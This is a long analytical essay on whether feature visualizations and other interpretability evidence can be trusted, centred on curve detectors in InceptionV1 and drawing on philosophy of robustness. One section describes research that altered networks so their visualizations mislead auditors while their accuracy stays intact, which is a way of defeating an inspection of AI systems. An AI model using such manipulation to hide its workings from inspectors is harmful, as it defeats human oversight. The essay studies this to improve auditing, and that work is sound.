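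The proposed remedy, VITAL, adjusts the image until the activations in several layers are distributed as they are in a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. ResNet-50 classified the resulting images as the intended class 99.9 percent of the time. This is partly to be expected, because the method reproduces the activations that the network's classification depends on. Results from a separate model, CLIP, are better evidence. It recognised the class in 67 percent of these images, compared with 69 percent of real photographs and 7 percent of standard visualizations.

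For a class unit, however, the reference photographs are photographs of that class. If a researcher supplied pictures of zebras, the result would look like a zebra partly because the researcher had supplied zebras. For a hidden unit, the references are patches of photographs that excite the unit strongly, so they may show the bird when the unit responds to the branch. VITAL tries to correct for this by giving more weight to activations that affect the chosen unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes another compromise, which is to generate images with probability

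q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, s(x) is the activation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, this gives ordinary images, and raising β favours images that excite the unit. Suppose one image is a billion times less likely than another but has an activation of 10 instead of 4. With β at 1, its higher activation makes up for a factor of only e⁶, or about 400, so the method would still almost always produce the more natural image.

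All three methods produce more natural images by relying on photographs, or on a model of what photographs look like. The images are therefore less independent of dataset exemplars, and that independence was one of the main reasons for optimising an image from noise.

### Networks that someone has altered

Geirhos and colleagues also deliberately altered InceptionV1 so that its last-layer units had completely different visualizations, while its behaviour on natural images stayed almost the same. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. The altered network chose the same label as the original for 99.5 percent of the photographs in ImageNet-V2 and 98.6 percent of those in NINCO. The researchers also changed the visualizations of hidden units in ResNet-50 without reducing its accuracy.

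The evidence can be manipulated in other ways too. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, changed units' dataset exemplars without changing their feature visualizations. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed optimised images by training the network further.

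Other researchers had proposed feature visualization as a way to audit AI systems before people use them. But if a company has a reason to hide something about the model it supplies, an inspector can't rely on visualizations of that model. Adding dataset exemplars doesn't solve the problem, because the company could have manipulated those too.

The altered networks prove that a network can classify photographs normally and still have misleading visualizations, but they don't show how often training produces such a network unintentionally. Geirhos and colleagues don't expect most networks to have been tampered with. They present the manipulation as a proof of concept that motivated the layer-by-layer comparison.

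Training adjusts a network according to its outputs on the training photographs. These don't include optimised images, so training doesn't directly reward the network for responding sensibly to such images. The altered InceptionV1 shows that two networks can produce nearly the same outputs on photographs and still have entirely different visualizations. So when an ordinary unit's visualization matches its behaviour on photographs, the network's accuracy can't fully explain the match. The match must also depend on how training tends to build units, and we have to check for it in each unit.

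For 3b:379, Cammarata's hand labels provide such a check, which an altered unit with an arbitrary visualization would have failed.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* concern how well anyone could use an idealised visualization of a unit to predict its activation for some other image. They assume that optimisation perfectly finds the images that excite the unit most and least, together with both activations.

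One answer is always available. If the lowest activation is 0 and the highest is 1, guess 0.5 for everything, and no guess will be off by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that without further knowledge no rule can guarantee anything better. Let D be any rule that turns the two extremes into predictions. For every unit f there is another unit f′ of the same general kind that has the same extremes and for which

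max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

An example with one variable shows why. Let the "image" be a single number x between 0 and 1. We know that the activation has its lowest value, 0, at x = 0.2 and its highest value, 1, at x = 0.8. Here are two units that fit:

f₁(x) = [max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.8)] / 0.3

f₂(x) = [max(0, x − 0.2) − max(0, x − 0.5)] / 0.3

The first stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5, then climbs to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there. The second starts climbing at 0.2 and reaches 1 at 0.5.

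| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two units agree at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, but at x = 0.5 one gives 0 and the other gives 1. Any single prediction at x = 0.5 is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Predicting only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum doesn't help, because the right answer for one unit is wrong for the other.

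(Both functions have flat stretches, so they reach their extremes at other points too. That isn't essential. Tilting the flat parts slightly would make 0.2 the only lowest point and 0.8 the only highest, and the values at 0.5 could still be about 0.01 and 0.99.)

These aren't exotic functions. Each is a tiny neural network with two neurons, and each only ever rises or stays level. The theorem therefore holds even for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls as x increases. Stronger knowledge helps in some cases:

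| What one already knows about the function | What its extremes can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It never falls, or never rises | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards | At best, an error of a quarter of the range |
| Its slope has a known limit | Something useful, if the limit is low enough |
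| It is a straight line in one variable | An exact prediction |

Both f₁ and f₂ climb at a rate of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so we could rule out both if we knew that the slope never exceeded 2. The activation starts from 0 at x = 0.2, so under that limit it could be no higher than 0.6 at x = 0.5. It would also have to be at least 0.4 there to reach 1 at x = 0.8. A guess of 0.5 would therefore be off by no more than 0.1.

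With more than one variable, even straight-line functions can share a minimum and a maximum but differ on other inputs. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. One unit outputs the brightness of the first pixel, and another outputs 1 minus the brightness of the second. Both output their minimum, 0, when the first pixel is black and the second is white, and both output their maximum, 1, when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

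This case depends on the fixed range of brightness, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The original method of Erhan and colleagues limited the overall size of the image instead. For a unit that computes a weighted sum w · x, the best image of size ρ is then

x* = ρ · w / ‖w‖

which is a picture of the weights themselves, and so reveals everything about how the unit responds except for an overall scale and a constant. A restriction on the image can therefore make a visualization more informative as well as distort it. But this works only for simple weighted sums, and 3b:379 is several layers of zeroed negative values away from being one.

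### Adding more measurements

We can easily tell the two units in the example apart with one more measurement: run each at x = 0.5 and see whether the output is 0 or 1. That doesn't determine the whole function, since it could still do something unexpected at 0.35, but further measurements narrow down the possibilities.

If the slope never exceeds L, we can say how quickly. Take measurements at points spaced h apart, and predict that the activation at any other point equals the one at the nearest measured point, which is never more than h/2 away. The activation can change by at most L for each unit of distance, so

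error ≤ L · h / 2

If L is 3.3, the error is at most about 0.17 when measurements are 0.1 apart and at most about 0.017 when they are 0.01 apart.

A tuning curve applies this idea to a single property, such as orientation. Its guarantee depends on how steeply the unit's response changes, and the curve detectors' responses sometimes change very steeply. If a unit's activation never changes by more than 0.1 standard deviations per degree, drawings 5 degrees apart determine it to within 0.25 standard deviations. But if it jumps by 3 standard deviations within half a degree, L is at least 6, and the bound for the same drawings becomes at least 15 standard deviations, which is useless. These numbers are invented, but the thin streaks in the heatmaps show that such jumps occur. The measurements still describe the broad shape of the response accurately, but they can't rule out a sharp change between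 two drawings.

The bound still holds for the set of all possible images, but nobody could ever collect the measurements it needs. InceptionV1 takes an image of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so trying only two values for each would require 2^150,528 images, a number with more than 45,000 digits. Assuming smoothness doesn't help much either, because tiny changes to an image can alter a network's response a great deal, which makes L large.

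Researchers can still make a more modest claim about how often a description fails. Suppose someone draws n photographs at random from a large collection and finds no exceptions to the description. If exceptions made up a fraction p of the collection, the chance of missing them all would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of a collection's photographs are exceptions, the chance that n photographs drawn at random include none is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if 1,000 photographs contain no exceptions, we can be 95 percent confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3 percent of the collection. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels. But the result covers only images like those in the collection, and someone has to judge reliably what counts as an exception. Rare exceptions could also still matter a great deal.

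### How much a worst case tells us about training

The theorems show that for every unit there is another that would mislead us, but they don't show that training ever produces it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, and they leave open how likely such units are in networks trained on real data. They think answering that would require solving some very large problems in learning theory.

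"Don't Trust Your Eyes" defends the relevance of its counterexamples. Functions like f₁ and f₂ are simple enough for a network to learn, and there are large families of similar ones, so the proofs don't depend on a single bizarre construction. This is a fair argument that misleading units are possible in practice. It doesn't show how common they are, because a function can be simple and still rarely result from training on photographs.

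One category in the theorems covers trained neural networks, and even there the extremes guarantee nothing. But the proof starts from the misleading function f′ and constructs a dataset for which f′ is the best possible fit. ImageNet wasn't constructed that way, so the result leaves open whether training on ImageNet produces misleading units.

The experiments with people offer some indirect evidence, because participants who saw visualizations predicted well above chance which photograph excited a unit. The theorem allows this, since a person's guesses can suit a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues note that for every unit an observer reads correctly, there is another that the same observer would read wrongly, and there is no known way to tell in advance which kind a unit is. But the units that would be read wrongly might hardly ever occur in trained networks. The participants' scores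 suggest that units in InceptionV1 are easier to read correctly than in the worst case, at least when the task is to tell very strong responses from very weak ones. They don't show that one can trust the visualization of any given unit.

The researchers also tested a prediction suggested by their theory, that units whose activation changes more linearly should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started with photographs that excited the unit and measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase turned as they optimised the images further. Units with less turning in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). A measure of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship (0.02). The researchers treat these results as preliminary. If the link holds up, it would help identify units whose visualizations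 deserve more trust, which the worst-case theorems can't do.

### Reading the weights instead

The theorems concern what someone can learn about a black box, meaning a function that one can observe only from outside. A researcher studying InceptionV1 can also examine its weights, which the theorems leave out. One of Olah and colleagues' central claims, made before the critique appeared, was that the weights connecting features can be studied and understood.

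In the one-variable example, the formula for f₁ contains the numbers 0.5 and 0.8, and the formula for f₂ contains 0.2 and 0.5. Someone who reads those numbers knows where each unit starts to respond, without a visualization or any measurements. The theorem still holds for an observer who sees only the extremes, but a researcher who can read the formulas has more information than that.

The reply only partly works for 3b:379. Its weights and those of the layers before it determine its activation for every possible image, so in principle they fully specify its function. In practice, nobody can understand about 50,000 parameters as easily as two numbers, and the role of the many small weights remains unclear. Reading the weights therefore greatly narrows the set of possible functions, but not to one.

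Making this reply also means conceding much of what the theorems were meant to establish. If a visualization is trustworthy only when someone has already worked out what the unit does from its weights, then most of the reason to trust it comes from the weights. Geirhos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that visualization is reliable only if we already know a lot about the network. They suggest building networks with more structure so that researchers have this knowledge from the start. But their proofs don't rule out getting it by taking apart an existing network.

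### Exploration and confirmation

On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore and to generate hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them. In their paper, they also say that anyone who proposes a new kind of visualization should run the layer-by-layer comparison on it.

This advice seems right even on the weaker reading of the paper's results. If only a minority of visualizations mislead, a researcher looking at one picture still can't tell whether it is misleading. A misleading picture does little harm if it only suggests an idea that researchers then test by other means, but it does much more if they use the picture itself as the test.

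The curve-detector study used visualizations in both ways. Combing is an example of exploration. The team noticed it in the pictures and could then look for its source in the circuit to check whether it was only an artefact of the optimiser.

The causality claim is different because *Curve Detectors* supports it with optimised images. This uses the images as confirmation, so under the advice of Geirhos's team the claim needs other support. The study's drawn curves are a better candidate.

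## Does converging evidence answer the objection?

A defender of the curve detectors can accept all the experimental findings about feature visualization and still claim that the neurons detect curves. The photographs, drawn curves and weights also support that claim, and none of them relies on images optimised to activate the neurons. If one of the five methods is weak, the other four might be enough.

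### The reply from agreement

Olah and colleagues presented the evidence for this reply in March 2020, in seven arguments for curve detectors. "Curve Detectors" stated the principle later that year: "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big."

Both texts came out before the first of the Tübingen experiments with people, and about three years before the 2023 critique, so neither contains a response to the critics. A defender can build a reply to the critique from them, but the researchers didn't make that reply themselves.

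Geirhos and colleagues also favour combining methods, but they warn that visualizations and natural images may be unreliable even together, because someone can manipulate exemplars too. The reply to the objection therefore needs evidence beyond these two sources.

The strongest form of the reply is that the methods have different weaknesses. A visualization may activate the unit through pathways in the network that no photograph uses. Photographs activate it through the usual pathways but contain many things besides curves. A drawing can contain only a curve, though it looks little like a photograph. Reading the weights requires no images, but it depends on knowing what the input units do. If 3b:379 doesn't detect curves, each method must have failed in a different way and still produced the same wrong answer.

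The methods also agree on the curve's orientation. The visualization of 3b:379 and the photographs and drawings that excite it most all show curves at about the same angle, and the strong weights into such a unit form an arc of the matching shape. Philosophers often illustrate this kind of agreement with the work of the physicist Jean Perrin, who compared several unrelated ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) and found that they gave similar values. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought this agreement would be a miracle if matter were not made of molecules and atoms.

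Agreement on an angle is stronger evidence than agreement on a word, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a faulty method gives a random orientation. That orientation would fall within 18 degrees of the visualization's one time in ten, because the window covers 36 of the 360 degrees. Three methods with independent faults would all give orientations in that window one time in a thousand. (The hand labels are not among the three, because the labeller took the orientation from the visualization.) Separate accidents are therefore a poor explanation of the agreement, but a single fault that pushed every method towards the same angle could still explain it.

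### Taking the pictures away

If the critics are completely right and visualizations provide no evidence, we would have to discard the optimised images of the ten units, including the varied sets. We would also have to discard the attribution pictures, which are visualizations of units in layer 3a, and any unit name that depends on a picture alone. This would weaken some of the curve-detector study's four claims much more than others.

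| Claim | What it loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Both kinds of evidence that the team named for it | Drawn curves and angles, the weights, the handmade network |
| Generality | Almost nothing | Drawn curves of many radii and colours, photographs of many kinds of curve |
| Purity | The varied visualizations, and the team's explanation for many photographs that seemed to contain no curve | Hand labels, photographs from every level of activation, the larger weights |
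| Family | Nothing essential | Rotated photographs, drawn curves, weights that repeat at different angles |

Drawn shapes are better evidence than optimised images that curves cause the unit to fire. Testing the unit with them is a controlled experiment, and it shows that a curve is enough to excite the unit with no optimiser involved. The causal claim therefore still has support, even though it seems the most vulnerable to the failures of feature visualization because the original argument for it relied on optimised images.

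The drawings don't show that the rim is what excites the unit in a photograph of a clock. The team wrote that its experiments with photographs could not establish the claim alone, partly because clear curves are rare in the dataset, and it turned to drawings for that reason.

The weights connect the two kinds of evidence, because the network applies the same weights to drawings and photographs. For a photograph of a clock, a researcher could add up the contributions from the 3a units that respond to drawn curves and compare the sum with everything else that excites 3b:379. This would replace the attribution picture with a number, and the researcher would identify the inputs by measurement. The researcher could also easily erase the numerals from the clock, leave the rim, and see how far the activation falls. Without a test like these, the claim that curves cause the unit to fire is secure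 for drawings and very plausible for photographs.

The handmade detectors in *Curve Circuits* are still evidence that the team's recipe works, because researchers can compare them with the natural detectors without visualizing the handmade ones.

The evidence on generality and family hardly changes without feature visualization. A researcher who had never seen a visualization could even have discovered the family by showing every unit in layer 3b the same set of drawn curves and keeping the units that each respond to a single range of orientations.

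The objection most weakens the claim of purity, that the unit responds only to curves. The team attributed the 45 percent of the unit's output that didn't come from curves or imperfect curves to labelling errors and noisy images, and their main evidence for the errors was the attribution pictures. Without those pictures, nearly half of the unit's output is unexplained. The photographs sampled at every level of activation still support the cautious conclusion that any other cause of firing must be rare or weak, but they give less support to the stronger claim that the unit has no meaningful second function.

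### When agreement counts

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the classic account of this kind of argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. Researchers also have to find out where the agreement stops and explain why. The curve-detector team did this with unit 4a:406, when it used photographs to correct the label that drawings had suggested.

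Wimsatt uses some simple mathematics to explain why several arguments are better than one long argument. Suppose that each step in a chain of reasoning has a probability p of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a chain of m steps contains no error is

(1 − p)^m

If there are instead m separate arguments for a conclusion, each with a probability p of failing, the chance that they all fail is

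p^m

If each step or argument independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a chain of three steps fails 27 percent of the time, while three separate arguments all fail only 0.1 percent of the time.

The case for curve detectors combines a chain of reasoning with a separate test. The chain traces the computation from the pixels to layer 3b in five steps. If each layer had a 5 percent chance of being misread, the chance of at least one mistake would be 23 percent. Testing the final unit with drawn curves provides evidence that doesn't depend on this chain. The team also tested earlier curve units with drawn curves, so they could catch a mistake partway along the chain.

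This advantage disappears quickly when the arguments share an assumption. Let q be the probability that the shared assumption is false and that every argument fails as a result. The chance that they all fail becomes

q + (1 − q) · p^m

If q is 0.05, three arguments that each fail 10 percent of the time have a 5.1 percent chance of all failing together, and a hundred such arguments would still have a 5 percent chance.

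Wimsatt's example of a hidden shared assumption comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all the models predicted that it would seldom matter. Then Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. When Wade examined twelve of the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model had at least three of these assumptions, and five models had all five. Some of the biologists who built the models were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish to reject it doesn't explain the mistake.

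Shared laboratory methods can have the same effect. Stegenga and Menon describe how cell biologists in the 1950s and 1960s came to believe in the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes after treating the bacteria in various ways, and biochemists purified it and studied its function. Most scientists later concluded that preparing the samples had created it. Using two kinds of microscope did not protect against this error, because the fault was in the samples examined with both.

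But a claim can be true even if all the evidence for it shares a weak point. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that the substance that transfers inherited traits between certain bacteria is DNA, including its chemical composition and the effect of enzymes that break down DNA. Critics objected that all six tests used the same purified material, which might have contained traces of protein. Avery's team was right about DNA even though, as the critics said, the tests weren't independent.

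Stegenga and Menon also distinguish two meanings of "independent". Methods can be independent because they use different equipment or different theories, as two types of microscope do. They can also be independent in the sense of probability, which depends on the hypothesis. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true with how probable it is if H is false:

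LR(E) = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The ratios of two pieces of evidence can simply be multiplied when

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) · P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) · P(E₂ | not H)

Different equipment doesn't guarantee either equation. In a hypothetical case from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and a drop of type A blood at the scene. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, compared with 40 percent and 40 percent of the others. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 percent. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 percent. Stegenga and Menon argue that one can't rule out such reversals merely by checking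 that a hair test and a blood test work differently, though they don't suggest that reversals are common.

Some shared assumptions are harmless. Every experiment on 3b:379 assumes that the software calculates activations correctly, but nobody has a serious reason to doubt that. Stegenga and Menon would worry only about shared assumptions that could reasonably be false.

Much of the philosophical criticism of converging evidence concerns agreement between theoretical models, which may involve no new observations. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen report that opponents mainly attack the requirement of independence and don't consider the apparent robustness real evidence. That criticism applies less to the curve-detector experiments, because each one measured something new about the network.

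Jonah Schupbach has proposed judging a new method by whether it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of this approach for models, but the approach is useful for curve detectors. Suppose the ten units respond to the shaded rims of solid objects. The exemplars would still contain curves, the visualizations might well contain them too, and the units would still respond in turn as a photograph rotated. The three methods would agree, and none would expose the mistake. A plain drawn curve with no shading would expose it, so it would be more useful here than many more photographs of curved objects.

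### What the curve methods have in common

Dataset exemplars and feature visualizations both show what excites a unit most. Olah and colleagues present them as complementary because visualizations show what causes the unit to fire, while exemplars show what it responds to in practice, including whether it responds to a second kind of thing. That is reasonable if the second kind excites the unit strongly, but one that excites it only weakly will appear in neither the nine top photographs nor the optimised image. Agreement between the two methods is therefore no evidence against a weak response to something else.

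The drawings share a different limitation with the pictures that inspired them, in that they tested an idea the researchers already had. The researchers recall understanding the basics of the curve units at first glance. They varied orientation and radius because photographs had suggested that the units were most sensitive to these, and they tested whether colour mattered after photographs had hinted that it didn't.

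The curve drawings are close to an independent test of whether curves excite the unit, because an idea that came from a misleading picture would probably have failed it. But they are a poor test of whether the unit responds only to curves. The team also tried angles, but not every other shape, so the unit could also respond to something that wasn't tested.

The hand labels, by contrast, cover weak activations as well as strong ones. But they come from one of the study's authors, and the larger weights can't rule out a weak response either. Almost everything the study established about weak activations in photographs therefore depends on one person's judgement, including the inspection of the sampled photographs if the same few researchers did it.

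In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily people find patterns in top examples. They studied BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, treated each number as a neuron, and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Someone who saw only these would have guessed that the neuron had something to do with song titles. But the top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and cases.

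The team then tested this more systematically on four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-example sets but only 14 percent of the random ones, so the patterns were mostly real features of the sentences. But they didn't show what a neuron responded to in general, since a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

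Bolukbasi and colleagues also replaced the neurons with random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. Annotators found patterns in 82 percent of the sets of top examples for these directions. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.80 / 0.82, or nearly 1, so a shared pattern in a neuron's top examples was essentially no evidence that the neuron was more meaningful than an arbitrary combination.

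They suggest three causes. The four collections occupy separate regions in BERT's internal space, so the furthest sentences in any direction differ from one collection to another. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ones at the edge tend to resemble each other whatever the direction means. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with one recording 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

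Image classifiers may be less prone to this illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues mostly studied one summary of each sentence in BERT's last layer and left images for future work. InceptionV1 also sets each unit's negative totals to zero, which gives single units a special role that the numbers in BERT's final layer lack. Still, the curve-detector team took its photographs from ImageNet alone. Testing 3b:379 on medical scans, cartoons or satellite images would be a simple way to check whether the description still holds.

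The BERT study also suggests why the case for curves is better than the case for song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands of activation and found that the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily from band to band. This happened in all four collections for 1.9 percent of the neuron-word pairs they checked. Chance would produce a steady trend in any single collection 1.7 percent of the time, and in all four far more rarely. Some directions in BERT therefore had a consistent meaning across the whole range of activation and in different kinds of text. The curve-detector team had also looked across the whole range, and their drawings served as a second collection very unlike the first.

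A result can seem solid because a lot of other work depends on it, which is easy to confuse with agreement between lines of evidence. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, distinguish this dependence, which Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment, from robustness. Curve detectors have become entrenched because researchers use them to explain units that respond to circles and spirals. Giving them up would mean relabelling many later units, but that inconvenience is not evidence that the original label is right. Counting the later labels as support also risks the circular reasoning that can arise when reading weights.

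### Putting numbers on the reply

A worked example shows how much one weak method can matter. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, we think there is a 10 percent chance that a unit detects curves. The odds are then 1 to 9. Let the likelihood ratios be 4 for the visualization, 5 for the exemplars and 10 for tuning experiments with drawn curves. If the methods are independent in the sense of probability, we multiply:

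posterior odds = (1/9) · 4 · 5 · 10 = 200/9

These odds are about 22 to 1, or a probability of 96 percent. Without the visualization, they fall to 50 to 9, or 85 percent. The probability that the unit doesn't detect curves rises from 4 percent to 15 percent, but a reasonable person would still think that it does.

The same critique does much more damage when researchers have only a visualization and exemplars for a unit. It lowers the probability that the unit's label is correct from 69 percent to 36 percent, so the label is then more likely to be wrong than right.

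The experiments with people suggest that visualizations carry some information, so a ratio of 1 may be too low. The middle column below halves the original ratio instead.

| Evidence for the unit | Visualization counts in full (4) | Visualization counts for less (2) | Visualization counts for nothing (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization, exemplars and tuning | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| Visualization and exemplars | 69% | 53% | 36% |

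These figures are too optimistic if the methods can all go wrong together. Suppose that each method would point to curves 80 percent of the time if the unit detected them. If it didn't, the visualization would do so 20 percent of the time, the exemplars 16 percent and the tuning experiments 8 percent. This gives the ratios of 4, 5 and 10 again. Then add a 2 percent chance of a shared mistake that makes all three point to curves whatever the unit does:

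P(all three | detects curves) = 0.02 + 0.98 · (0.8 · 0.8 · 0.8) ≈ 0.522

P(all three | doesn't) = 0.02 + 0.98 · (0.2 · 0.16 · 0.08) ≈ 0.0225

The combined ratio falls from 200 to about 23, and the probability that the unit detects curves falls from 96 to 72 percent. Adding more methods wouldn't help much if the same mistake affected them too, because the combined ratio could never exceed 1/0.02, or 50, which limits the probability to 85 percent.

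The result depends heavily on which methods the mistake affects. If it affects only the visualization and the exemplars, their combined ratio falls from 20 to 12.6, but the tuning experiments still multiply it by 10, so the probability is 93 percent instead of 72. A mistaken impression formed from pictures could easily affect how someone interprets more pictures, but it is much harder to see how it could make a unit's activation rise and fall as a program rotates a curve. This is the best reason to think the reply succeeds for causality.

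The same experiments need new likelihood ratios for purity, because a likelihood ratio depends on both the evidence and the claim. Drawn curves excite a pure curve detector, but they also excite a unit that detects curves and responds weakly to something else. Suppose the visualizations get a ratio of 1.5, the exemplars 2, and the drawings 1.5 because they include angles. If the odds again start at 1 to 9, the three together raise the probability of purity to only 33 percent. Adding the hand labels with a ratio of 3 raises it to 60 percent, but most of that increase depends on how much one trusts a single labeller.

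## How far does the defence reach beyond curve detectors?

The ten curve detectors took months to study, but the circuits team named many other units in InceptionV1 after much less work. Converging evidence can support a label only if someone has gathered it for that unit, so the other labels have to be judged by how researchers arrived at them.

### A catalogue of a thousand units

In 2020 the circuits team published a catalogue of the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, ending with layer 3b. The catalogue sorts them into families such as lines, curves, colour contrast, fur and boundaries between objects. It grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network.

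The team used much the same kinds of evidence as for curves: feature visualizations, photographs, and the weights into and out of each unit. But many units received only "a few minutes of cursory investigation". A few families have detailed articles of their own, including the ten curve detectors and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which together make up about 2 percent of the catalogue.

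The team itself called the families ad hoc and said it suspected that some were real but that others were categories of convenience or low-confidence guesses. It had particular trouble with layer 3b, where many units seem to be on the way to detecting some part of an animal but still respond to many other things.

Some of the quick labels still seem well supported. One unit in layer 3a seems to detect the absence of colour, and almost all its large weights are negative and come from units that respond to colours. Suppose its constant is 1, and each colour unit has a weight of −1 and outputs 1 when its colour is present. The total is then 1 for a grey patch and zero or less for a patch with any colour. Anyone could check the label without an optimised image by showing the unit grey and coloured squares.

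The boundary detectors in 3b are a harder case for the defence, because their visualizations and exemplars suggest the wrong label. The team says that one might take them for more edge or curve detectors from those images. The weights correct this by showing that the detectors combine several cues, including changes in colour and in fineness of detail, and that they mostly respond the same way whichever direction the change runs.

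That fits poorly with a statement in the curve-detector study. The researchers point out that anyone can look up a unit's visualization and top photographs online within seconds, and they call the two together "strong evidence of what a neuron does". Their first impression of the curve units mostly held up after months of work. But that is one family, picked partly because it was easy to study, so we can't infer from it how often a first impression is right.

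### Which labels are exposed, and whether depth matters

The negative results most weaken labels based on a visualization and a few photographs. On the rough numbers used earlier for such a unit, its label goes from probably right to probably wrong if the visualization no longer counts as evidence. The occlusion result also weakens such labels.

The evidence doesn't show that visualizations are good in early layers and bad in late ones. The visualizations of unit 3a:189, in an early layer, fail to show the direction of the stripes it seems to respond to, whereas people did very well on a unit in the late layer 5a that apparently responds to yellow and black.

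Depth matters much more for what else a researcher can do.

| Kind of unit | Where it appears | Checks that need no optimised image |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, lines, colour contrast | First three layers | Drawn patterns, weights traced back to the pixels |
| Curves, circles, fine against coarse detail | 3a and 3b | Drawn shapes, weights from inputs that researchers have already tested |
| Fur, whiskers, rough outlines of heads | Mainly 3b | Photographs at every level of activation, edited photographs, weights if the inputs are well understood |
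| Dog heads, cars | 4a and later | Photographs, edited photographs, removing the unit |

A short program can draw a curve, but nobody can write a short program that draws every dog's head. Tracing the weights gets harder too. With the 5 percent chance of misreading each layer assumed earlier, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 23 percent for a trace to 3b to 40 percent for a trace to 4e, the tenth layer. (The 5 percent is probably too kind to the later layers, where more units respond to several things.)

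So most labels in the first three layers are probably fairly safe, because a sceptic could easily test them even where the team didn't. Labels in the later layers rely on pictures because there was often little other evidence.

Unit 372 in layer 3b is somewhere in between. An automated method that compares units with a set of labelled images matched it most closely with cats. The circuits team thinks it detects whiskers pointing left, which is more plausible so early in the network, but plausibility doesn't settle the question. Because cats and whiskers turn up in the same photographs, a test would need to erase the whiskers from photographs of cats, or draw whiskers without a cat.

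### Object detectors that mostly detect something else

A quick label rests on both visualizations and the photographs that most strongly activate the unit. The photographs also have problems as evidence, which critics of visualization barely discussed.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested units that other researchers' measures would count as whole-object detectors. They worked mainly on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They recorded how 233 units in its last convolutional layer and nearly 5,000 units in the next two layers responded to the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

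One popular measure, called precision, looks at the 60 photographs that excite a unit most. If more than 75 percent show the same kind of object, the unit counts as a detector of that object. Another compares averages:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

Here μ_A is the unit's average activation for photographs of class A, and μ_rest is its average for everything else.

Unit 1199 in the first of the two later layers scores very high on both measures. Of its top 60 photographs, 59 show monarch butterflies, and its selectivity is 0.92. Its average activation is 39 for photographs of monarchs, which implies an average below 2 for all others. Most people who saw those 60 photographs would readily call it a monarch detector.

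But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, and the other 1,182 fall below the top 60. Monarchs appear at every level of the unit's activation, and 72 of them don't activate it at all. If we lower the bar to catch more of them, other things flood in. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of monarchs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other photographs below it. The unit scored 0.82, but the researchers report that more than 99 percent of the photographs above this threshold were not monarchs.

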